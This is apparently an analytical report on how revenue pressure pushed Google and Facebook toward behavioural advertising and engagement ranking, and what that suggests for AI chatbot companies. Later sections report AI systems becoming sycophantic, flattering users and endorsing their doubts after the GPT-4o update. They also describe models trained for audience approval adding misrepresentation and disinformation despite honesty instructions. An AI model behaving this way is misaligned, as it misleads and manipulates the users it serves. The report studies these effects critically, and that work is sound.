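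In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), Evgeny Morozov objects that Zuboff emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. His objection suggests that ordinary competition for profit could have led Google to exploit its data even if share prices had never fallen. GoTo's early start supports that reading. In *The Surveillance Business*, Rob Lucas criticises Zuboff's earlier work with James Maxmin, in which great entrepreneurs discover what individuals already want. Her history of Google also depends heavily on the insights of a few people at a few dramatic moments, which may lead her to give the crisis of late 2000 too much weight.

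### Contextual and behavioural ads

Google's early ads were mostly contextual, meaning that Google chose them by what the user was viewing or searching for at that moment. Behavioural advertising relies on a stored record of what the user did before. Google continued to link ads to search words after 2000, contrary to Zuboff's claim that it stopped doing so and aimed ads at individuals instead. In December 2002, it was still telling advertisers that their ads would appear when users searched for words the advertisers had bought (Google, 2002), and its 2004 prospectus describes advertisers bidding for search words.

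Google's first ads on other companies' pages were contextual as well. AdSense for content, which it launched in early 2003, analysed the text of a web page and picked ads to match. Someone reading a news story about a sports team might see an ad for tickets.

Zuboff is right that Google was making money from behavioural data, because clicks helped decide which ads it showed, but she wrongly equates this with building a profile of each user. The distinction matters for judging the harm, although contextual advertising can also be intrusive. When Google announced Gmail in 2004, people objected to its matching ads to the content of their private messages.

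### What Google did once it was rich

In 2004 Google stopped disabling ads in the United States and Canada when an advertiser chose someone else's trademark as a search word. A company might then have to buy ads on its own name to keep competitors from appearing above it. The airline in Brin and Page's example was in a similar position, except that Google did not sell places in its ordinary results. Google said the change would give users more useful ads. It had $454.9 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2004, so a shortage of capital cannot explain the decision, but the approaching stock market listing might have contributed.

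Google openly introduced behavioural advertising only in March 2009. The year before, it had completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick, which placed ads on other firms' websites. The new system, which Google called interest-based advertising, used a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, to record visits to YouTube and partner websites. It sorted users into interest categories and chose ads to match. Users could edit their categories or opt out. A recession had slowed Google's growth by then, so it may have wanted the extra revenue, but it had earned about $4.2 billion in profit in 2008 and did not depend on investors for money.

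Google's size made this kind of targeting more valuable, because a company that places ads on thousands of websites can track the same person across them. It also made Google harder to avoid. In April 2025 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology, both of which it had entered through DoubleClick. Websites and advertisers with few alternatives cannot easily object to how a company collects data.

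Zuboff could reply that the crash mattered because it made Google dependent on advertising, and that this dependence led to everything that followed. That argument is stronger than the claim that Google turned to behavioural advertising during the emergency, because a company that gets 95% of its revenue from ads will keep looking for ways to earn more from them. But Google would probably have become an advertising company anyway, so the crash is only partly to blame.

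On this evidence, an AI bust would be more likely to speed up an advertising business that a firm had already started than to create a new one. The most intrusive targeting might not follow immediately, since at Google it came years after the crash, when the company had the reach to make it work and plenty of its own money.

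## Facebook's search for mobile revenue after its stock market listing

Google was short of money when it turned to advertising, but Facebook (now Meta) had billions of dollars when it came under pressure in 2012. Facebook's history therefore helps separate the effects of impatient shareholders from those of a cash shortage.

Facebook listed on the Nasdaq in May 2012 at $38 a share, and within months the price had fallen below $20, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Zuckerberg: Facebook Is Now a Mobile Company*. Investors doubted that its revenue could keep growing quickly. Users were moving from computers to phones, but Facebook had begun the year with "no ads in our apps at all", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said.

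### The move to phones

Facebook reported that 543 million people a month were using it on mobile devices at the end of June 2012, 67% more than a year earlier. By December the number was 680 million, out of 1.06 billion users. Daily visits from computers were falling slightly in the United States and some other important markets, according to Facebook's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2013), part of its annual report. Phone screens had no room for the column of ads that ran beside the page on a computer, so Facebook could lose revenue even if people spent as long on it as before.

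Facebook began selling mobile ads in the first quarter of 2012, before the listing. The percentages it published for mobile's share of ad revenue imply that these ads brought in about $13 million in the first half of the year, less than 1% of ad revenue, though the true amount could be a few times larger because of rounding. The table shows the next six quarters. The mobile shares come from Facebook's results announcements, and the dollar amounts for 2012 match those in Digital Commerce 360.

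| Quarter | Ad revenue | Mobile share | Mobile ad revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2012 | $1.09 billion | 14% | $0.15 billion |
| Fourth, 2012 | $1.33 billion | 23% | $0.31 billion |
| First, 2013 | $1.24 billion | 30% | $0.37 billion |
| Second, 2013 | $1.60 billion | 41% | $0.66 billion |
| Third, 2013 | $1.80 billion | 49% | $0.88 billion |
| Fourth, 2013 | $2.34 billion | 53% | $1.25 billion |

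Mobile's share of ad revenue rose most in the second quarter of 2013, when it reached 41% (Facebook, 2013). It was close to half by the third quarter and more than half in the fourth. Mobile ads accounted for more than 90% of the growth in ad revenue between the last quarter of 2012 and the last quarter of 2013. Over the same year, the number of mobile users rose by 39% while mobile ad revenue quadrupled, so most of the increase came from earning more per user.

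The share price took longer to recover. It was still about $27 when Facebook published its first-quarter 2013 results, according to Fox Business' *Facebook first-quarter revenue up 38 percent*. In January 2014 it jumped from $53 to $60 after the fourth-quarter results, eWeek reported.

### Four ways to raise ad revenue

An advertising company's revenue is the product of four terms:

ad revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × average price per ad

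This is true by definition, because the first three terms multiply to the number of ads shown, and Facebook calculated its average price by dividing ad revenue by that number. If people spend 10% more time on the service and nothing else changes, revenue rises by 10%, which would have been about $700 million for Facebook in 2013. The real gain would probably be smaller, since extra advertising space tends to lower the price unless advertisers also spend more.

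Facebook's most important step was to put ads in the News Feed, the main list of posts on the service. Phone users, who had previously seen no ads on Facebook, now saw them. The average price of an ad also rose, because ads in the middle of the feed are more prominent than ads at the side and get more clicks. The share of advertisers using the News Feed rose from 50% to 65% in the last quarter of 2012, according to Digital Commerce 360.

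Better targeting also raised the price of Facebook's ads. Custom Audiences, which Facebook launched in the third quarter of 2012, let a company match its customer list against Facebook's users and advertise to the customers it found. Look-alike targeting found other users who resembled the company's best customers. Partner categories used data from outside companies to identify groups such as people who bought fashion apparel or were shopping for a car. By January 2014 Facebook offered more than 1,000 of these categories in the United States, according to *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2013 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its earnings call.

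Much of this was behavioural advertising, often based on what people had done outside Facebook. Facebook launched Custom Audiences within about four months of its listing, whereas Google waited almost five years after its own to introduce such advertising openly. Facebook must have begun developing the product before its share price had fallen very far, but it kept expanding its targeting throughout 2013.

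In late 2012 Facebook also lowered the minimum price it would accept in its ad auctions, which increased the number of ads it sold but reduced the average price. Its faster iPhone apps led people to load the News Feed much more often. The company told investors that its spending on product development focused on "increasing user engagement over time".

The next table shows the change in the number of ads and in their price from the same period a year earlier. The full-year 2013 figures come from Facebook's *Form 10-K* for that year.

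| Period | Ads shown | Average price per ad | Ad revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | +42% | +18% | +69% |
| 2012 | +32% | +3% | +36% |
| Fourth quarter of 2012 | +46% | −4% | +41% |
| 2013 | +20% | +36% | +63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | −8% | +92% | +76% |

In the first months after the listing, Facebook earned more mainly by showing more ads. A year later, it was showing fewer ads at almost twice the price. Daily users had grown by 22% by then, so the average daily user was seeing about a quarter fewer ads. Each user was also spending more time on Facebook, which means ads per minute fell even further.

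The fall in the number of ads shown does not mean that advertising had become less intrusive. It happened mainly because people were moving from computers, where Facebook showed small ads in the side column, to mobile devices, where ads appeared among posts from friends. Facebook also counted some News Feed ads only once a day per user, however often it displayed them.

Zuckerberg told investors in January 2014 that Facebook was trying to improve the quality of its ads, not just increase their number. He said the company surveyed more than 35,000 people every day, and that their opinion of mobile ads had improved in the second half of 2013 even as the number of those ads grew. The rate at which people clicked on News Feed ads had stayed about the same. These results support his claim that Facebook had not simply made money by annoying people, but Facebook ran the surveys itself, and people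 can like a relevant ad without knowing what data was used to target it.

### Ranking by engagement

Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement before it listed. In 2010 its engineers described to software developers a formula called EdgeRank, which favoured recent posts, posts by people the user often interacted with, and posts that had drawn reactions such as comments. In its annual report for 2012, the first after the listing, Facebook described a similar method, which took into account how many friends had liked or commented on a post, who had written it and what type of post it was.

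By 2018 Facebook's system ranked posts in four steps, according to notes on a Facebook webinar for news publishers. It gathered the posts available to a user and collected signals about them, such as who had posted them and when. It then predicted how likely the user was to like, comment on or share each post, and combined the predictions into a score.

In January 2018 Facebook changed what counted towards that score. Engagement had declined during 2017, as CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reported from internal documents, and the company wanted to act quickly. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave different actions different numbers of points and took account of the relationship between the two people. Staff chose this goal in November 2017 and had a first version ready a little over a month later, by the end of the year, according to CNN Business.

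A like was worth one point, a reshare five, and a written comment between 15 and 30 depending on its length, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. An emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, Nieman Lab (2021) reported. Leaving out the adjustment for relationships, the calculation was roughly:

score = sum of (points for each action × predicted chance of that action)

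A like earned one point, a reshare five and a comment 15, whether the comment was angry or kind. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post attacking a politician has a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a comment and a 2% chance of a reshare, so it scores 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.60 and appears higher. If all three actions were worth one point, the photo would appear higher, with a score of 0.21 against 0.10.

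Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that one of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care struggled, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had an interest in changing the formula. But in 2019 Facebook's own researchers reported similar complaints from political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India, which said the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

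Facebook's internal testing is better evidence than these complaints. Staff stopped using a prediction of later resharing to rank posts about civic affairs and health. In an undated internal document, an employee proposed doing the same for all posts and wrote that the change had "proven effects on misinformation". The employee also planned to test how it would affect growth measures, including the number of sessions. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement, according to Newser's summary of the Journal's reporting.

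Facebook said it changed its ranking algorithm in 2018 to favour posts that led to interaction between friends and family. A spokesperson told Canal Meio that the company had tested several versions before the launch and kept revising the formula. Another told CNN Business that the change was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. The company also argued, in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that political division had older causes.

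The company did revise the formula, cutting the value of an emoji reaction to between zero and two points by September 2020. Managers may also have sincerely expected comments between friends to be better for people than passive viewing. However, they chose the new measure when engagement was falling, and it was itself a measure of engagement. That made it hard to tell a feed that people valued from one that provoked them into replying.

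### What the trials revealed about time spent

Lawsuits over harm to children have produced evidence about time per user, the second term of the revenue equation. *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* reports that lawyers at a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit increases in time spent. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, he agreed that "we focused on time spent as one of the major engagement goals", but said this had changed around 2017, according to Fortune (2026). He had also set goals for teenagers' time while the company was trying to increase both revenue and users.

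Facebook bought Instagram, the photo-sharing app, in 2012. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". The email was an exhibit in a case that several American states brought to trial in Oakland in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

Accounts differ on whether the goals ended. Daily Journal reported that internal "milestones" projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the service valuable. A forecast is different from a target that staff have to meet, but Kelly Stonelake, a former employee who is suing Meta, told Tech Policy Press that managers often framed growth goals in terms of engagement, how often people opened the app, and time spent.

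Courts have begun to hold the company responsible. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked as a child. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that the New Mexico judge added $567 million in August, most of it for treating young people. Meta is challenging both results, according to Fortune (2026).

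Meta settled the Oakland case in the trial's second week. It agreed to pay states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rival companies adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). It admitted no wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The judge has since approved the agreement (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

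At the Oakland trial, Meta's lawyer accepted that some users struggle but said research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of its apps and lower wellbeing. He pointed to the time-management tools Meta introduced in 2018 and the more restricted accounts for teenagers it added in 2024. Both sides cited the same internal survey, in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps and 41% felt positive.

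The minimum payment averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS News reported for Meta in 2025. The design changes, which came a decade after the emails about time spent, could matter more. They limit autoplay and infinite scroll (the continuous loading of new posts) for teenagers in the participating states, which directly reduces the incentive to hold their attention.

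### How far Facebook resembles an AI firm in a bust

Facebook had about $9.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2012. That year its operations produced $1.6 billion in cash, and it raised $6.8 billion by issuing shares. Investors were still willing to fund it after its share price fell, and it raised another $1.5 billion by selling shares in December 2013. It could therefore have left its apps free of ads for years without running out of money.

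A low share price can hurt even a company that has cash. Facebook paid its staff partly in shares, recording $906 million of such pay in 2013. If the share price halves, a company has to give an employee twice as many shares to pay the same amount. Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes, so shareholders could not force him out, but he still had good reason to want the price to recover.

This pressure explains only part of what Facebook did. It had begun selling mobile ads before the listing, and it would have needed them anyway because its users were moving to phones. In late 2010, while still private and making a healthy profit, it greatly increased the number of ads on many of its pages. The falling share price probably made the company move faster in 2012 and 2013, but it is hard to tell how much faster because no comparable firm stayed private through the same change.

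The later events fit the pessimistic argument less well. In 2014 and 2015, after the share price had recovered, Zuckerberg was setting goals for how much time users spent on Facebook. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking in 2018, it was one of the most profitable companies in the world and was worried about falling engagement. Once a firm depends on advertising, it has a reason to increase the time users spend on its products, whether or not its investors are nervous.

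Like Facebook in 2012, OpenAI in late 2026 has investors who want faster growth and users who mostly pay nothing. But OpenAI has not gone public and is spending far more cash than it takes in, so it has less freedom to wait than Facebook had.

A general bust might also stop chatbot companies from copying Facebook, which earned more from fewer ads because advertisers were willing to pay much higher prices. In 2012 Facebook's average ad price fell in Europe, which it attributed partly to the region's weak economy. If an AI bust spread to the wider economy and advertisers cut their budgets, a chatbot company would find it harder to raise prices and would have more reason to show extra ads or keep people talking for longer.

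## What happens when a system is optimised for engagement

Engagement optimisation means ranking content or training a model to increase some measure of use. Facebook did this in 2018 when it changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments. Optimising for engagement can improve a product, since people tend to return to things they find useful, but it can also make a product harder to stop using without making it more useful.

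### Why people can use a product more and benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who looked only at how much the guest ate would refill the bowl, but the guest might prefer the host to take it away.

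Online, the chips are posts or videos. After each one, there is a chance q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item appeals to impulse, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. An item that the user wants is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The averages for one visit are:

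items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items users want. The second covers the extra items they view on impulse after they have had enough, which take up time but give them no benefit. Users in the model can foresee the net benefit of a visit and stay away if it is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the company chooses items with more impulsive appeal.

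| Chance that an item appeals to impulse (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Use rises by half while the benefit falls to nothing. After one more small push, the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company would see steady growth and then a sudden loss of users.

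The company could also reach 15 items by improving its content until the user really wanted 15, which means raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93 and leaving p at zero. The net benefit would then be 7.5. Both visits would be the same length, so a company that measured only length could not tell them apart.

Impulsive appeal can also be good for users, since a lively video may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. If a higher p makes each item more valuable, say v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the user views nearly 19 items. In this case, some engagement optimisation would help users, but pushing it to the maximum would leave them with no net benefit.

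Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy but misreads the data. The problem can therefore arise without a shortage of money, though a shortage could make it worse. Real users may take months to notice that they regret their visits, and a firm that puts little weight on future income has less reason to worry about losing them later. A firm short of money might also cut the surveys that could reveal the regret.

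The model fits a feed better than a chatbot. Many people open a chatbot to get something done, and a better answer can end their visit sooner, so a longer session may be a sign of worse service.

### Ranked feeds on Twitter, Facebook and X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

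The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the tweets varied). The ranked political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, rating them 0.06 standard deviations higher, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The audit therefore supports Kleinberg and colleagues' worry about political content but not about the feed as a whole. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they valued in political tweets, where the ranking did most to spread anger.

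Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility toward the reader's opponents as the engagement-based feed. A company that replaced engagement with stated preferences could therefore please its users more and still reinforce their prejudices.

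The audit had limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to build the alternative feed from. They also measured people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade.

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But after three months, their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation had not changed significantly.

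This is compatible with the Twitter audit. A tweet can make someone briefly angrier at their opponents without changing their general opinion of them. Guess and colleagues also changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else kept writing posts for people whose feeds were still ranked by the algorithm. If ranking makes politics angrier by changing what people write, this kind of experiment would miss much of the effect.

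An experiment on X suggests that Guess and colleagues could also have started too late to detect an effect on people's views, because their participants had already been using ranked feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off for people who already had it made no significant difference to their views. People who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed after the ranking is switched off.

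This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

Meta took the 2020 experiments as good news. Researchers who had worked on them disputed some of Meta's statements, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, and a representative of *Science*, which published the studies, told Meta that they did not exonerate the company.

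Political attitudes are in any case a poor measure of whether people benefit from a product. The evidence on well-being is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switch changed well-being significantly. Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook altogether are less favourable to the company, including *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, whose title summarises its result. But leaving Facebook takes away the whole product, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking. The firmest finding from the feed experiments is that ranking by engagement gets people to spend more time on the platform, which is also the finding that matters most to a company short of revenue.

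### How feedback changes a language model

A feed algorithm chooses among posts that other people have written. A language model writes its own, so feedback can change the content itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with people comparing two answers to the same question, or with users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer turns these judgments into a reward, often by training a second model to predict which answers people will like. The language model then writes many answers, the second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

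If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training strengthens agreement along with everything else they like. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can turn a bias in people's preferences into a larger bias in the model. In a standard form of the training, and if two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good, the effect is:

new odds of an agreeable answer = old odds × (odds that people prefer it)^(1/β)

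Here β determines how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model gives agreeable and candid answers equally often, and people slightly prefer the agreeable one, choosing it 55% of the time (odds of 1.22 to 1). If β is 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.22 ten times, which raises them from even to about 7.4 to 1. The model then gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

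Sycophancy need not begin with this training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier researchers found it in models trained only to predict text, while a later test of OpenAI's models at that stage did not. It also describes ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. Across 11 models, the models did so an average of 45 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of the moral conflicts tested, they supported whichever side the user took. The ELEPHANT study also found that preference-training data rewards this behaviour, so the training would probably increase it even where it did not create it.

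*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three behaviours separately: giving up a correct answer when a user objects, repeating a user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A developer who fixed one could easily miss the others. For example, a model that keeps its correct answer to an arithmetic problem when a user objects may still tell people they were right to quarrel with their sister.

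Developers can also use training to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward so that it no longer favours agreement. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) borrows from the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for surveys that gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. But a firm short of revenue would have a reason not to use such methods if less agreeable answers received fewer thumbs-up or brought fewer people back.

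### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed both models to stay truthful.

For each subject, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20, each with a different biography. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on the messages. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the results for harmful content.

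The table gives the results for the version that included the comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task | Model | Gain | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
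| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
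| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

In the sales task, one trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In the election task, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained model described the same candidate as fighting the "radical progressive left". In the social media task, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, though the news story said at least 78.

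Harmful content rose in nine of the ten rows. In the exception, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so success with an audience does not always require dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, which suggests that some of the damage came from the training itself rather than from anything the audience rewarded.

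The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the figures come from different ways of training Llama. It also reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more in every hundred.

The main weakness is the simulated audience. GPT-4o mini may choose sales pitches that people wouldn't, or miss a falsehood that a customer would spot. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. El and Zou ran no such check for the election or social media tasks. The social media task also measured engagement only by which of two posts a simulated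 user preferred, not by time spent.

The experiment shows that training for popularity can make a model less honest even when its instructions call for honesty. It does not show how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot, which developers would normally also train for accuracy and safety.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was using several such rewards when a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

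The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy back. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

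In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

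By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It promised to test future models for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as noting that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. He thought using such data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment of its own mistake. The company also made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

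The episode happened about a year and a half before investors became reluctant to fund OpenAI, and the company's account does not mention revenue. That suggests a firm can make this mistake without a financial emergency. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model even though its test users had liked it, which counts against the most pessimistic view. But this sycophancy was extreme enough for people to notice in a weekend, and a milder version might have kept the good ratings and stayed in the product.

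### Product tests, ratings and time spent

Critics often accuse AI companies of training chatbots "for engagement", which can mean quite different things.

A company may use engagement to choose between versions of a product without training a model on it. OpenAI has documented that it looks at usage patterns, as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences, in A/B tests before a launch. Such a test can favour a habit-forming version, but only if staff happen to have built one.

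Training on users' ratings goes further, because it reinforces whatever kinds of answer score well, including some that nobody at the company thought of. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update also documents this. Ratings at least record a judgment, however hasty, since a user who has just spent an hour with a chatbot can still click thumbs-down.

Training on time spent or return visits, which is common in feeds, leaves out even that judgment. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists how long a user is likely to spend on a post among its models' predictions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest engineers trained ranking models to predict longer sessions and other signs of lasting use. In tests on real users, this raised engagement and the rate at which people came back, and Pinterest now uses it in several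 parts of its service.

There is less evidence for chatbots. The closest documented case is Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes experiments that trained Ash partly on whether users were likely to return, alongside signals related to their welfare that limited how it could bring them back. Slingshot defends this by arguing that people have to return to get any clinical benefit, and that those who use Ash more see their symptoms of depression improve more. The causation may run the other way, since people who feel a chatbot is helping them will probably use it more.

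OpenAI's published list of what its rewards measure includes whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The list does not include time spent using ChatGPT, although it ends with "and so on". A claim that OpenAI trains ChatGPT directly on time spent would therefore go beyond what the company has disclosed.

In *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a learning algorithm chose how fast a talking robot in a public place spoke and how much detail it gave. Its choices depended on what it was rewarded for. When rewarded for users' ratings, it settled on a normal speed, with either short or detailed answers. When rewarded for a clean end to the conversation, it favoured short answers at a normal speed. When rewarded for getting people to speak at least twice, it favoured slow, short answers or fast, detailed ones. The slow answers may have increased engagement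 partly because they were less clear and prompted people to ask for clarification.

With a chatbot, the behaviour that lengthens conversations could be much more harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may both start romantic conversations and talk for longer. But a reward model trained on these logs to predict conversation length would give romantic messages a high score either way.

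A company under revenue pressure would find time spent and return visits attractive as rewards because they cost almost nothing to collect. Slingshot chose return visits partly because surveys of depression symptoms burden users and many people drop out, whereas its software logs every return automatically. Longer conversations would earn more for a company that sells ads, as Facebook does. But a subscriber on a fixed fee costs more to serve the longer they talk, so the company mainly needs them to renew.

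## Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began 2026 with no ads in ChatGPT, and by late October it was selling them in 89 countries.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

In May 2024, Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI and described the combination of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to the marketing site Digital Applied (2026). Twenty months later, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced a test of ads. The ads began on February 9, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only US adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan saw them. The table lists the main steps, with dates from OpenAI's announcements.

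| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| January 16 | OpenAI announces the test |
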